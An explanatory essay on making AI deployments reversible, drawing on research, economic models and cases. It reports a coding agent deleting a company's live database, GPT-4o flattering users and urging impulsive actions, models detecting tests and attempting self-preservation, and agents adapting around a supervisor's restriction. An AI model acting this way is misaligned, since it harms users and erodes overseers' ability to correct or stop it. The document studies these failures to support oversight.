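# Designing AI deployments that can be reversed if the system proves misaligned

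## What it means to reverse an AI deployment

Deploying an AI system means putting it to regular use, where its outputs affect people outside the team that built it. In public services, the system is often an automated decision system, which is software that makes or strongly influences decisions about people. Some of these systems apply rules written by programmers, such as "query the claim if the stated income differs from the tax record". Others use machine learning, in which developers train a model to pick up patterns from examples instead of writing the rules themselves. AI agents also act through other software, for example to make bookings and payments, delete files and send messages.

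An AI system is misaligned if its behaviour serves something other than the intentions of the people it was deployed for. The cause may be a bad specification or what the model learned. Testing before launch catches some misalignment, but tests have become less trustworthy. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), in which AI scientists from many countries set out shared research priorities, warns that models can now often detect when someone is testing them. An organisation may therefore discover misalignment only after it has reorganised its work around the system.

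A fictional benefits office receives 20,000 claims a month. Each caseworker can decide 100 claims a month, and the office used to employ 200 caseworkers, exactly enough to decide them all. It now employs 40, who decide 4,000 claims a month, and an AI decides the other 16,000. The head of the office then learns that the AI has been refusing eligible people with irregular earnings, and wants to go back to how things were.

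### Four things "reversal" can mean

The head of the office could use "reverse" to mean stopping the software, which a technician can do in minutes. The 40 caseworkers would then face 20,000 claims a month and leave four in five undecided. Restoring the service is a separate job that requires 160 more trained people or another system that can do the work.

Correcting past decisions is a separate task from shutting down the system and restaffing the office. After a year of operation, 192,000 AI decisions are on file, and neither of those steps changes any of them. Correcting a wrong decision also doesn't always undo the harm it caused. If a family lost its flat after a wrongful refusal, a corrected decision would get it the money it was owed but not the flat.

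Each part of a reversal can happen without the others. An office can rehire all its caseworkers while the AI's risk scores still flow to a fraud unit through a data link that nobody closed. A tribunal can order the correction of every past refusal while the system keeps producing new ones. A government can compensate people in a settlement but leave the fraud marker on their files.

### A definition with four blanks

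Reversibility is the degree to which an organisation can stop a deployment, continue the work by other means and undo the deployment's effects, within a cost and time it stated in advance. Anyone who calls a system reversible should specify which function can be taken over, by whom, at what cost and how quickly. An auditor can check a claim such as "Our own staff can take over disability claims within 30 days for $2 million", whereas "We can always switch it off" omits most of these details.

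Whether a deployment can be reversed depends partly on who is able to reverse it, as PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, found out. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent working on a test version of the company's software deleted its live database with a single command to its hosting company, Railway. The founder, Jer Crane, began rebuilding what he could from payment records, calendars and emails, while rental firms could not find bookings for customers who had come to collect their cars. PocketOS could not restore the database itself, but Railway kept separate disaster backups and was able to restore the data.

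The time available to cancel a deletion also depended on how it was made. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the episode, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted data through the company's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel, while deletions through the programming interface, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface.

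Reversibility, the ability to withdraw an AI system, is easy to confuse with resilience. Singapore AISI describes the resilient handling of AI risks as identifying, resisting, absorbing, recovering from and adapting to them. Running its AI in two data centres makes a benefits office more resilient to a flood, but does not help it withdraw the AI. Repair also differs from reversal, because it changes the running system so that it behaves better while the organisation continues to depend on it.

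An off switch is only one component of reversing a deployment. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI while it runs, divides the off switch on a commercial AI platform into four powers: to slow access, to suspend a customer, to retire a model version after notice, and to close the platform. All four restrict access to a model, but none provides another way to decide claims. The supplier holds all four, so if the model office rents its AI, the supplier can force a reversal by retiring the model version on a date the office didn't choose.

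### Undoing a single action

Most technical work on reversal concerns single actions by agents. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, first launched a framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which lists the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine its risk. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a November preprint, provides the most detailed scale. It sorts actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

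| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act freely |
| R1 | Restorable | The earlier state is on record, the responsible party can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
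| R3 | Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access rights and physical changes | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it; includes disclosure | Never act autonomously |

An action does not qualify for R1, even with a log of what happened, if the person who needs the old state back lacks the authority to restore it or if someone outside has already acted on the new state. The scale also puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the message. By that standard, a benefits AI does something irreversible each time it sends a decision letter. The office can change the decision later, but the claimant has read the letter and may have borrowed money or moved out because of it.

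Waghmare and Sufi also ran small recovery experiments. In one, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed another part of it, and the experimenters then restored the copy from before the agent's edit. In every variant, this erased the second writer's work along with the agent's edit. Similarly, if a benefits office reloaded last year's database to remove wrongful refusals, it would also lose every correct decision, change of address and newborn child entered since. Correction therefore has to be selective, which makes it much slower than restoring a backup.

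Sufi, with AI assistance, reviewed a sample of the software tools that the two coauthors had classified, and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the draft class. The review rated 67 tools harder to undo than the draft had, and six easier. One coauthor's assisted review is weak evidence about the true classes, but it is a reason to be cautious about a vendor's first answer to "can we undo this?"

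Other researchers have tried to build ways to undo an agent's actions. *GoEX* (2024) proposed letting agents act first and having users check afterwards, with software that can roll back the action or confine the damage. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to shared systems that many organisations could use to reverse agents' actions, much as banks void fraudulent payments. They cautioned that physical injuries cannot be undone, and that an easy undo may make developers and users careless, because whoever operates the rollback bears the consequences of their lapses.

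*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents working software that logs each action and pairs it with a compensating one, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but fails to get a car, the software retries, then looks for an alternative and, if both fail, cancels the bookings in reverse order. If it finds no compensating action, it treats the original as having had no side effects. Waghmare and Sufi make the opposite assumption and place unrecognised actions in R4. Their default is safer but more tiresome for users, who must approve more requests.

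Operators can also intervene before an agent's actions take effect. *Cordon* (2026) holds back an agent's outside effects until the whole task has passed a check. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each proposed action a reversibility score between 0 and 1. A step with an exact inverse scores *w*, the human annotator's confidence. A step that someone can only compensate for scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where the loss may be a cancellation fee, for example. An irreversible step scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and *POLAR* blocks anything that scores under 0.80. If *w* is 0.95, it allows an action with a loss of 0.1, which scores 0.855, but blocks one with a loss of 0.2, which scores 0.76.

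The gate sometimes reduced task performance. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models in three simulated customer-service settings, and average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. The four weaker models improved at airline bookings, while the two strongest got worse there and in retail. Task scores do not measure prevented harm, so the gate may be more useful than these scores suggest, but an organisation would notice the lost work before it noticed any harm prevented.

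Such tools are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of the 435 works it coded. The tools are also suited to failures that return an error within seconds, such as a failed car booking, and misalignment seldom does. When the model office's AI wrongly refuses a claim, the log records a successful operation, and tens of thousands more operations may follow before anyone objects. Perera and colleagues let users write prompts that search for errors of meaning, but the users must already know what to look for.

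### Keeping a restriction in force

Stopping can fail when a system keeps learning. Han and Boyle's research agenda *From Emergence to Reversibility* (November 2026) calls a multi-agent system reversible if an authorised supervisor can withdraw a capability from the group of agents, keep it withdrawn while the agents adapt, and later rebuild useful cooperation on the basis of fresh evidence and authority.

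Their example is a delivery network. Planner agents issue routes, checkers verify them and dispatchers send out vehicles, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Over time, the checkers learn to keep old verified routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken communication links. Deliveries get faster and every agent stays within its permissions. When the supervisor then closes a region, the control still operates but has no effect, because vehicles keep entering the region on stored routes. A gate at dispatch that required current authorisation for each region would have worked if someone had built and tested it before the old control became ineffective.

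Han and Boyle put the condition formally. Let *J* be an intervention that the supervisor has authority to make. *Risk(J)* is the worst-case chance that the prohibited effect still occurs over a set period, and *Service(J)* is the useful work that continues. The acceptable interventions are those for which

*Risk(J)* ≤ ε and *Service(J)* ≥ *u*,

where ε is a ceiling on risk and *u* a floor on service. The system stays reversible as long as at least one such intervention exists at every step of its growth. Shutting everything down satisfies any ceiling and fails any floor above zero. The model office would do slightly better, since its caseworkers still decide 4,000 claims a month, but with a floor of 10,000 a shutdown would not count as an acceptable intervention there either.

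Two further points from Han and Boyle apply beyond the delivery network. Fault tolerance can work against restriction, because a repair agent cannot distinguish a link that the supervisor cut on purpose from any other broken link. Stopping a system also requires less evidence than restarting it, so they suggest separating the right to restrict from the right to restore. They report no experiments. Their definition covers only what the system can do from now on, and they accept that physical consequences may persist. Past decisions and the people harmed by them need other remedies.

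### What a withdrawn system leaves behind

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, starts from the other end, after the software has gone. Frimpong sorts what remains in the institution into six kinds of residue and gives a test question for each:

- Legitimacy: do outsiders still distrust the institution, whether or not the system affected them?
- Accountability: can the institution name the person responsible for remedying the harm today?
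- Capability: could the staff do the old task competently now, without the system?
- Data: do current records still contain classifications that the system produced?
- Procedure: does the workflow still assume that the system's outputs exist?
- Equity: do particular people still bear unresolved harm from its decisions?

Whether the service can come back depends on capability and procedure. Data residue makes it harder to correct decisions, equity residue is the harm to people, and without accountability nobody is responsible for dealing with either. None of the four senses of reversal covers legitimacy. An institution could stop the system, restaff, correct the files and compensate everyone, and people might still not believe its letters.

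The evidence for Frimpong's typology is uneven. The first case is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and dropped after the tool learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". No independent account shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring, and Frimpong says that any lasting influence is an inference. The second case is documented. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, and it treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. That figure counts the authority's accusations, so it doesn't measure the algorithm's errors alone. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and at one point that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments.

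The Dutch record therefore supports three of the six kinds of residue, namely equity, legitimacy and accountability. Frimpong uses the Amazon case only to show that capability and procedural residue are plausible. Neither case is evidence for data residue, which is supported instead by earlier literature about biased records.

### A rollback that took five days

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 is a good test of the definition because the technical side went about as well as anyone could hope. The company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had not intended this. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down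 ratings, and its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt before launch that the model was slightly off, but trial users liked it, and OpenAI released it.

By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a repair, and on Monday it began rolling back fully to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The detection lag, the time between a system's first harmful decision and the decision to stop it, was three or four days.

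Filling in the blanks gives a strong result for the software and the service. The function was ChatGPT's default behaviour, OpenAI alone could restore it, and it did so within about five days of the first release. The cost was presumably modest, since the company still had the old version and had been running it the week before. Because the old version did the same job, switching back to it both stopped the new model and restored the service. The model office has no equivalent replacement to switch to.

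Reverting the model did not undo the effects of its conversations. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. Someone who resigned on Saturday with the model's encouragement had still resigned on Tuesday. Every one of those replies was R4 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, and OpenAI described no follow-up with the people who had received them. The deployment was therefore almost fully reversible in two of the four senses, but hardly reversible in the other two.

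### What systems of rules can teach about AI

The best-known systems withdrawn from public services used older technology. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud from 2013. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over fortnights, and the Dutch system SyRI linked records from different agencies to flag people for fraud investigation. As far as the public record shows, all three relied mainly on rules and data matching, though the Dutch state kept SyRI's risk model secret.

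Much of what happened to them also applies to learned AI, because it happened after the computer had issued its decision. A demand for money does the same damage whether a formula or a neural network produced it. In both cases, the caseworkers who left are no longer available, and the appeals office has the same capacity.

Wrong decisions are likely to be harder to find when a learned system made them. Once a court has found a fixed rule unlawful, officials can search the files for every case in which it was applied. A trained model's errors don't follow a written rule, so someone may have to reopen the cases one by one. A fixed rule also does not find a way around a restriction, as the agents in Han and Boyle's example do, or behave differently when tested. Singapore AISI also notes controlled experiments in which AI systems attempted to preserve themselves. The older cases therefore indicate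 roughly the minimum difficulty of restaffing, correction and compensation, but they provide little evidence about stopping a system that adapts. The Dutch childcare algorithm, which did learn, suggests that this minimum is already high.

Robodebt is better understood as misaligned through its specification, even though the software did what the government asked. What the government asked was unlawful. Officials run a welfare system on behalf of the public, under conditions that parliament has written into law, and a system that breaks those conditions serves something other than what the public intended. One could object to using Robodebt as an example because it did what the officials in charge wanted, and they were the people it was deployed for. But by that standard, any abuse of a public service would count as alignment if someone senior had ordered it.

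The objection does point to a real difference in who wants the system stopped. OpenAI wanted to withdraw its own update within days because the update was making its product worse. An agency whose unlawful system is bringing in money as planned has a strong reason to defend it. In such a case, the answer to "by whom" has to be someone outside the agency with the power to order a stop, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament.

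## Whether a way back is worth its price

An organisation has to pay for a way back before it knows whether it will need one. The model office could keep some of its former caseworkers on the payroll, or pay its supplier for the right to leave the contract early. If the AI then works as intended, the office will have paid for insurance it didn't need.

The argument for keeping deployments reversible anyway rests on three premises. When an organisation deploys a system, it does not know whether the system will do serious harm. It will learn more by using the system. Some of the steps it takes at deployment, such as dismissing experienced staff, are very hard to undo. If all of this is true, being able to undo those steps is valuable even before anything has gone wrong, and an organisation that ignores this value will take hard-to-reverse steps too often.

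### The irreversibility effect

Economists first worked out the value of keeping a choice reversible by studying land and forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, compared developing a natural area with preserving it when nobody yet knows what it will be worth to later generations. Development is permanent, but preserved land can still be developed later. If the planner expects to learn more, preservation therefore has an extra value, called quasi-option value, that a plain comparison of expected benefits leaves out. This value does not depend on a fear of losses, because Arrow and Fisher's planner is risk-neutral and would be as happy with a sure $10 as with an even chance of $20. It exists because the planner can act on what they learn only if the land is still undeveloped.

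In the same year, Henry studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Planners often replace an uncertain quantity with its average and treat it as known. Henry proved that this shortcut leads even risk-neutral planners to take irreversible decisions more often than they should, which is the irreversibility effect. *Metis AI* (2026) likewise argues that most AI systems maximise expected value in a one-shot calculation and so undervalue keeping options open.

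Even when the quasi-option value is positive, developing the land may be profitable enough to outweigh it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that a planner should start smaller if they may be unable to scale down later, and larger if they may be unable to scale up. A benefits office that can buy AI at a good price only this year therefore has a reason to buy more now.

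### A two-year example

Suppose the model office's AI saves $10 million a year. With probability *p* it is harmful and also does $30 million of damage a year to claimants and the office. The office learns whether the AI is harmful after one year of use. It plans for two years and can either dismiss its spare caseworkers and sign a contract it cannot leave, or pay $3 million extra at the start for the option to withdraw the AI after the first year.

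| Result over two years ($ million) | AI is harmless | AI is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| No way back | 10 + 10 = 20 | −20 − 20 = −40 |
| Way back | 10 + 10 − 3 = 17 | −20 − 3 = −23 |

The expected result is 20 − 60*p* without the way back and 17 − 40*p* with it. The two are equal when *p* is 15%. Between 15% and 42.5%, the office should pay for the way back. Above 42.5%, it should not deploy, because even the reversible version loses money on average.

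The general rule is short. If *b* is the yearly benefit, *d* the yearly damage and *c* the price of the way back, the office should pay when

*c* < *p* × (*d* − *b*).

At a 20% chance of harm, the right side is $4 million and the price is $3 million, so the exit is worth buying. A manager who used Henry's shortcut would calculate that the AI is worth an average of 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $4 million in each year, expect to keep it for the second year, and see no point in paying for an exit. This is a mistake because the office will know by the second year whether it has a good AI or a harmful one.

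The result depends heavily on the assumption that a year of use reveals the harm. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance, and the same is true of an exit. If *q* is the chance that harm comes to light within the year, the rule becomes *c* < *q* × *p* × (*d* − *b*). When *q* is one half, the way back is worth its price only if the chance of harm is above 30%, and above 34% the office should not deploy the AI at all. When *q* is below 45%, the reversible version is never the best choice, because whenever it is better than the cheap version, not deploying is better than both.

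Noticing the harm is also not enough if nobody acts on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from the investment literature that a sequence of decisions contains a real option only if there is a credible right to act, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision still to come. An agency that would defend its system whatever the appeals showed gets nothing for its $3 million unless an outside body orders the withdrawal, so its *q* has to be the chance that harm comes to light and that such an order follows.

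The argument also fails when harm arrives all at once. If a year's damage occurs in the first week, reversing the deployment recovers none of what was lost, and the office has to rely on prevention or a smaller launch.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In the example, the office has one moment when it knows enough and can still change course. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted that such moments come by themselves. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that when a technology is new, people can easily change it but do not yet know its harmful effects. By the time they do, other industries, habits and investments have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

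Refrigerants are a good illustration. In a 2024 guest feature for Business & Finance, the economist Joshua Gans recalled that Thomas Midgley's invention of Freon was key to refrigeration, and that governments banned it after it had damaged the ozone layer. Chemists did not connect such gases with ozone loss until 1974, more than four decades after Freon went on sale. By then, refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans all over the world used these gases.

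In the example, *q* is low in the early years and *c* is high in the later ones. Better forecasting would help, but Collingridge thought that people choosing a new technology often knew too little even to put probabilities on its effects. He recommended favoring decisions that remain correctable, where people can find a mistake quickly, fix it cheaply and keep other options open in the meantime. For the model office, this means paying for the way back at the start, while the experienced caseworkers still work there and the supplier still wants the contract.

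Collingridge's remedy is incomplete as a rule for spending money, because spending more can make almost any decision more correctable. The break-even calculation helps even when nobody can estimate *p* well, because the head of the office only needs to know whether the chance of harm is more than 15%, not whether it is 20% or 35%.

### Waiting for time to tell

In the best-known economic model of this problem for AI, waiting is the main safeguard. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's capability.

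In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, society learns about the risk of a disaster only by waiting, and each year without one lowers the estimated chance that one will ever come. That chance starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance to about 8%.

A sector should switch when

extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*,

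where *μ* is the current belief that a disaster will come, *λ* its yearly arrival rate if it does, *η* the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back, and *L* the loss from being stuck. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. In the example, half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. If the new technology improves faster, it takes almost 60, because the potential damage grows faster too and a short delay matters less when the future is so rich.

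The inequality also supports an argument for reversibility that Acemoglu and Lensman do not pursue. If *η* is zero, the right side is zero, and every sector should adopt as soon as the new technology produces more than the old. If someone can halve *η*, the sector needs only half the extra output to justify switching. Greater reversibility can therefore justify using AI earlier. But Acemoglu and Lensman treat *η* as fixed, so nobody in their economy can pay to reduce it. They also assume that everyone sees the disaster as soon as it begins and that a sector that can switch back suffers no damage. An agency that takes a long time to detect a disaster would have to be more careful than their formula suggests.

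Forty years is a long time to go without a useful technology, and the most serious objection to waiting is that delay also harms people. A patient may die of something that an AI would have caught. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs only one way, so calling a harm irreversible cannot by itself justify delay. This objection is weaker against keeping a deployment reversible than against waiting, because a reversible AI is in use from the first day.

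### Learning by using

Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that society will not learn what it needs to know just by waiting. In Gans's two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses in which AI is already deployed. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the argument, lists misinformation and disruption to education as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

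If adoption is reversible, this turns the advice around. More use brings more knowledge, and society can withdraw if the news is bad. Gans finds that full adoption is right as long as the chance of harm is below

(1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*),

where *δ* is the weight on the second period. (The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff in its own proof gives a plus.) With the model office's benefit and damage, and equal weight on both years, the limit is 50%. Without learning it would be 33%. This is the two-year example with a free way back, and the $3 million price brings the limit down to 42.5%.

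If adoption is irreversible, how much to deploy depends on the planner's initial beliefs. An optimist, who would deploy even without learning anything, should hold back to avoid being stuck with a harmful system. A pessimist may have a reason to deploy a little. Suppose the model office puts the chance of harm at 35% and has no way back. Deploying fully would lose $1 million on average. Gans's payoff formula implies that the office would do better to give the AI about 46% of its planned caseload and expand if no harm appears, for an expected gain of $1 million. Full deployment with the $3 million way back would bring in $3 million.

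How much the two sides disagree in practice depends on how good tests are. The next table adds two versions of waiting to the example. In both, the office tests the AI for a year without using it, then decides whether to use it in the second year.

| Chance of harm | Deploy, no way back | Deploy, way back | Wait, tests reveal everything | Wait, tests reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14 | 13 | 9 | 7 |
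| 20% | 8 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 30% | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 40% | −4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

*Expected result over two years, in $ million.*

At a 30% chance of harm, waiting is worth $2 million more than the way back if the tests are perfect and $4 million less if they are useless. Two years is a short horizon, and over ten years a one-year wait would lose a smaller share of the benefit. But current models can often tell when someone is testing them, so an office should be wary of assuming that its tests are perfect. Gans's assumption that full adoption reveals every harm within one period is also optimistic for wrongful refusals that claimants may not recognise as wrong.

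### Who decides how far to go

Firms that ignore part of the damage AI may do to others will adopt it too fast, and Acemoglu and Lensman work out how a regulator could slow them down. A tax on each sector's use of AI, set at the expected damage its firms would otherwise ignore, would produce the best pace of adoption. If separate taxes are impractical, barring the most dangerous sectors from using AI until a set date can still be better than no rule. Either way, the regulator needs some idea of how much damage AI could do in different sectors. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic about the harm than society is and that the regulator cannot see what they believe. A tax on realised damage then fails because optimistic developers do not expect to owe much, and adjusting the tax to their stated beliefs fails because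 they would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule instead. If the uncertainty is large, the regulator first allows release to a limited number of users, then either approves full release or orders the product withdrawn, depending on the results. Small tests are fairly productive in their model because the chance that a test yields information is (*m*/*k*)^*α*, where *m* is the number of users in the test, *k* is the number needed for certainty, and *α* is less than one. If *α* is one half, a test on a quarter of the users needed for certainty has a 50% chance of yielding information.

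When nobody can reverse a release, Guerreiro and colleagues' rule reduces to allowing or forbidding the product immediately, based on its expected value. For Gans, a small irreversible launch can still be worthwhile. They disagree because they model irreversibility differently. Guerreiro and colleagues give the second period no weight, which also removes the chance to expand after a good test. Gans keeps that chance, which is more realistic for an office that could add claims to the AI's workload month by month.

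In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that can only grow, and people learn about it both from use and as time passes. They show that a regulator who doesn't know what the firm knows or wants gets the best guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may scale in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The firm may go slower than the cap. This works because the firm in their model has more to gain and less to lose from expansion than society has, so if it holds back, it has probably learned something that would make society want to hold back too.

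A ministry could apply the idea to the model office by letting the AI decide 4,000 claims a month at first and raising the limit as appeal results arrive. The caseworkers not yet replaced would be the way back. Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. But hindsight is a poor test by their own standard, because a regulator has to set the limit using what is known at the time.

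None of these four models includes the cost of reversibility. Each assumes it, rules it out or treats it as a matter of chance. The models support the claim that an organisation may use a system sooner and more widely if it can withdraw it, but an organisation deciding how much to spend on reversibility has to supply its own cost estimates.

### Carelessness

Knowing that a deployment can be reversed could also make people less careful beforehand. Chan and colleagues raised this worry about tools that undo an agent's actions, and it also applies to whole deployments. If the head of the model office knows that the AI can be withdrawn, they may think a shorter trial before launch is enough.

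A little carelessness could erase the advantage of reversibility. At a 20% chance of harm, the reversible deployment is worth $9 million and the irreversible one is worth $8 million. That advantage disappears if the office's laxness raises the chance of harm to 22.5%, or if the office neglects its monitoring and would catch only three in four harmful systems. Gans finds a related effect even among perfectly rational planners, who gain less from learning about AI through use once they have invested in limiting its damage.

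Even with a way back, a harmful AI leaves the office $40 million worse off than a harmless one, compared with $60 million if the office cannot withdraw it, so the incentive to be careful falls by a third. An organisation can make up for that by holding a reversible system to the same launch tests as an irreversible one, and by charging the first year's damage to the budget of whoever approved the launch. The charge matters because the people who decide often do not bear the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that limited liability, which caps what a developer can lose, weakens taxes on realised damage for the same reason.

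### Rivals who skip the expense

Unlike a benefits office, a private insurer that uses AI to decide claims has competitors. If it spends $3 million on a way to reverse the deployment and a rival doesn't, the rival can charge less for as long as nothing goes wrong. Whether the careful insurer wins in the end, when the rival's system fails, depends on how much of the damage falls on the rival.

Suppose an insurer faces the same figures as the model office but bears only half of the $30 million in damage, while its customers bear the rest. Withdrawing a harmful AI then saves the company $5 million in the second year instead of $20 million. The company will pay for a way back only if the chance of harm is above 60%, although the payment is worthwhile for society from 15%. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly find that, across whole economies, firms that ignore part of the social damage adopt technology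 too early. Competition widens the gap between what is worthwhile for firms and for society, but the gap would exist without it. Requiring every insurer to maintain a way back addresses both problems within one country.

Such a rule may not be available between countries. The argument there is mostly about slowing the development of the most advanced AI, where whoever slows down risks being overtaken. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats a rival's progress as the deadline. Using judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan assumes that a leading developer can tolerate a delay of about 12 months. The delay is worthwhile only if safety research during that time reduces the risk. In Gan's scenario, a developer that spends the delay on safety before resuming development can cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, at a cost of 13% of the value of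 its services over five years. Both risk figures come from the forecasters' opinions, and the 8% also assumes that safety research is at least moderately productive.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives nearly the same deadline. In its model, a leader can pause alone for 12.0 months before a follower overtakes, or 11.9 months if AI development takes twice as long. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model already assumes a follower that needs 12 months to catch up. If the estimate is roughly right, competition limits how long a leading developer can wait on its own. Competition is a much weaker reason to refuse a way back that causes no delay and, in the model office's case, gives up 15% of what a harmless AI would save.

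## Graceful degradation and fallback systems

A $3 million budget for reversing an AI deployment has to cover something that can do the AI's work. Usually this is a fallback, a weaker system or human process that takes over when someone switches off the main system. Engineers have long built machines to degrade gracefully, which means they lose function step by step as parts fail and lose their most important functions last.

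### Specifying and measuring degradation

*Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) describes a method that lets programmers specify in advance which kinds of worse behaviour are acceptable. The method arranges specifications in a lattice, ordered from strict to loose, and pairs each with a set of constraints. A program follows its preferred specification as long as it can meet the strongest set. If a crash or a broken network link means it can meet only a weaker set, it may also do things that are "undesired but tolerated".

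The model office could write such a list for its claims. Normally it decides claims in order of arrival, after checking incomes against tax records. If the link to the tax office fails, it accepts payslips. If it also loses half its capacity, it handles claims from people with no other income first and makes the rest wait. The list never allows the office to refuse people without any checks, so a system that did this would have failed even if it kept running smoothly.

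Shelton and Koopman (2002), in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*, tried to put a number on the property. They give each component a utility of 1 when it works and 0 when it has failed. A group of components is critical if the whole system is useless without it, like a car's brakes but unlike its radio. The score for a system with *n* components is

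log₂(number of combinations of working components that leave the system useful) / *n*.

A system that needs every component scores 0, and one that can get by with any of them scores 1.

One example is a simulated elevator in which dispatcher software tells the car where to go. If the dispatcher fails, the car stops at every floor, so passengers wait longer but still arrive. A seven-floor version with 91 components scored 0.83, compared with 0.77 without the software that works out the car's position when a floor sensor breaks.

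The logarithm makes a score of 0.83 look better than it is. Only about one in 58,000 combinations leaves the elevator working, and all of those need the same 12 components, including the drive motor and the door motor. Anyone buying a system because of such a score should also ask which parts it cannot work without. The score also doesn't measure how much utility remains after a failure, which Shelton and Koopman left for later work.

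### A service with three functions

Suppose the model office's software has three functions. Paying existing claimants is worth 60 points, deciding new claims 30 and answering enquiries 10. In a chained design, nobody can decide a claim until the enquiry assistant has summarised it, and the payment run starts only when the day's decisions are complete. In a separated design, each function can run without the others, caseworkers can decide claims from the original documents, and the office keeps last month's payment list ready to send to the bank.

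| What has failed | Chained design | Separated design |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| Enquiries | 0 | 90 |
| Enquiries and AI decisions | 0 | 66 |
| Enquiries, AI decisions and payment software | 0 | 56 |

After the decision AI fails, the 40 caseworkers still handle a fifth of new claims, which adds 6 points to the 60 for payments. If the payment software fails as well, the office can still pay most claimants from last month's list. The office values this at 50 points because the list leaves out new claimants and recent changes, and the caseworkers' decisions bring the total to 56. The two designs perform identically until something breaks, so a manager comparing them on an ordinary day would see no reason to pay for the separated one.

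Using last month's list is an example of a technique developed in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions* (Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2007) for data stored across many machines. When the latest data is unavailable, the system answers from an earlier state, and Zhou and colleagues measure the degradation by the number of updates that state is missing. The earlier state has to be coherent, so the system can't just take the newest surviving copy of each record. Suppose a child moves from the mother's claim to the father's, and the office then loses the latest version of the mother's record. If it combines her old record with his new one, it pays for the child twice. Zhou and colleagues' designs cover only reading old data. Accepting new updates while the system is degraded is harder, and the office would have to do so as soon as a claimant on last month's list reported a new job.

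### Fault tolerance, fail-safe design and surprises

A fault-tolerant system keeps working normally as long as the number and type of failures stay within a limit. With three copies of its payment database, the office can lose two without any claimant noticing. Zhou and colleagues point out that beyond the limit, such a system either stops or gives wrong results. Graceful degradation is meant to reduce the harm when that happens.

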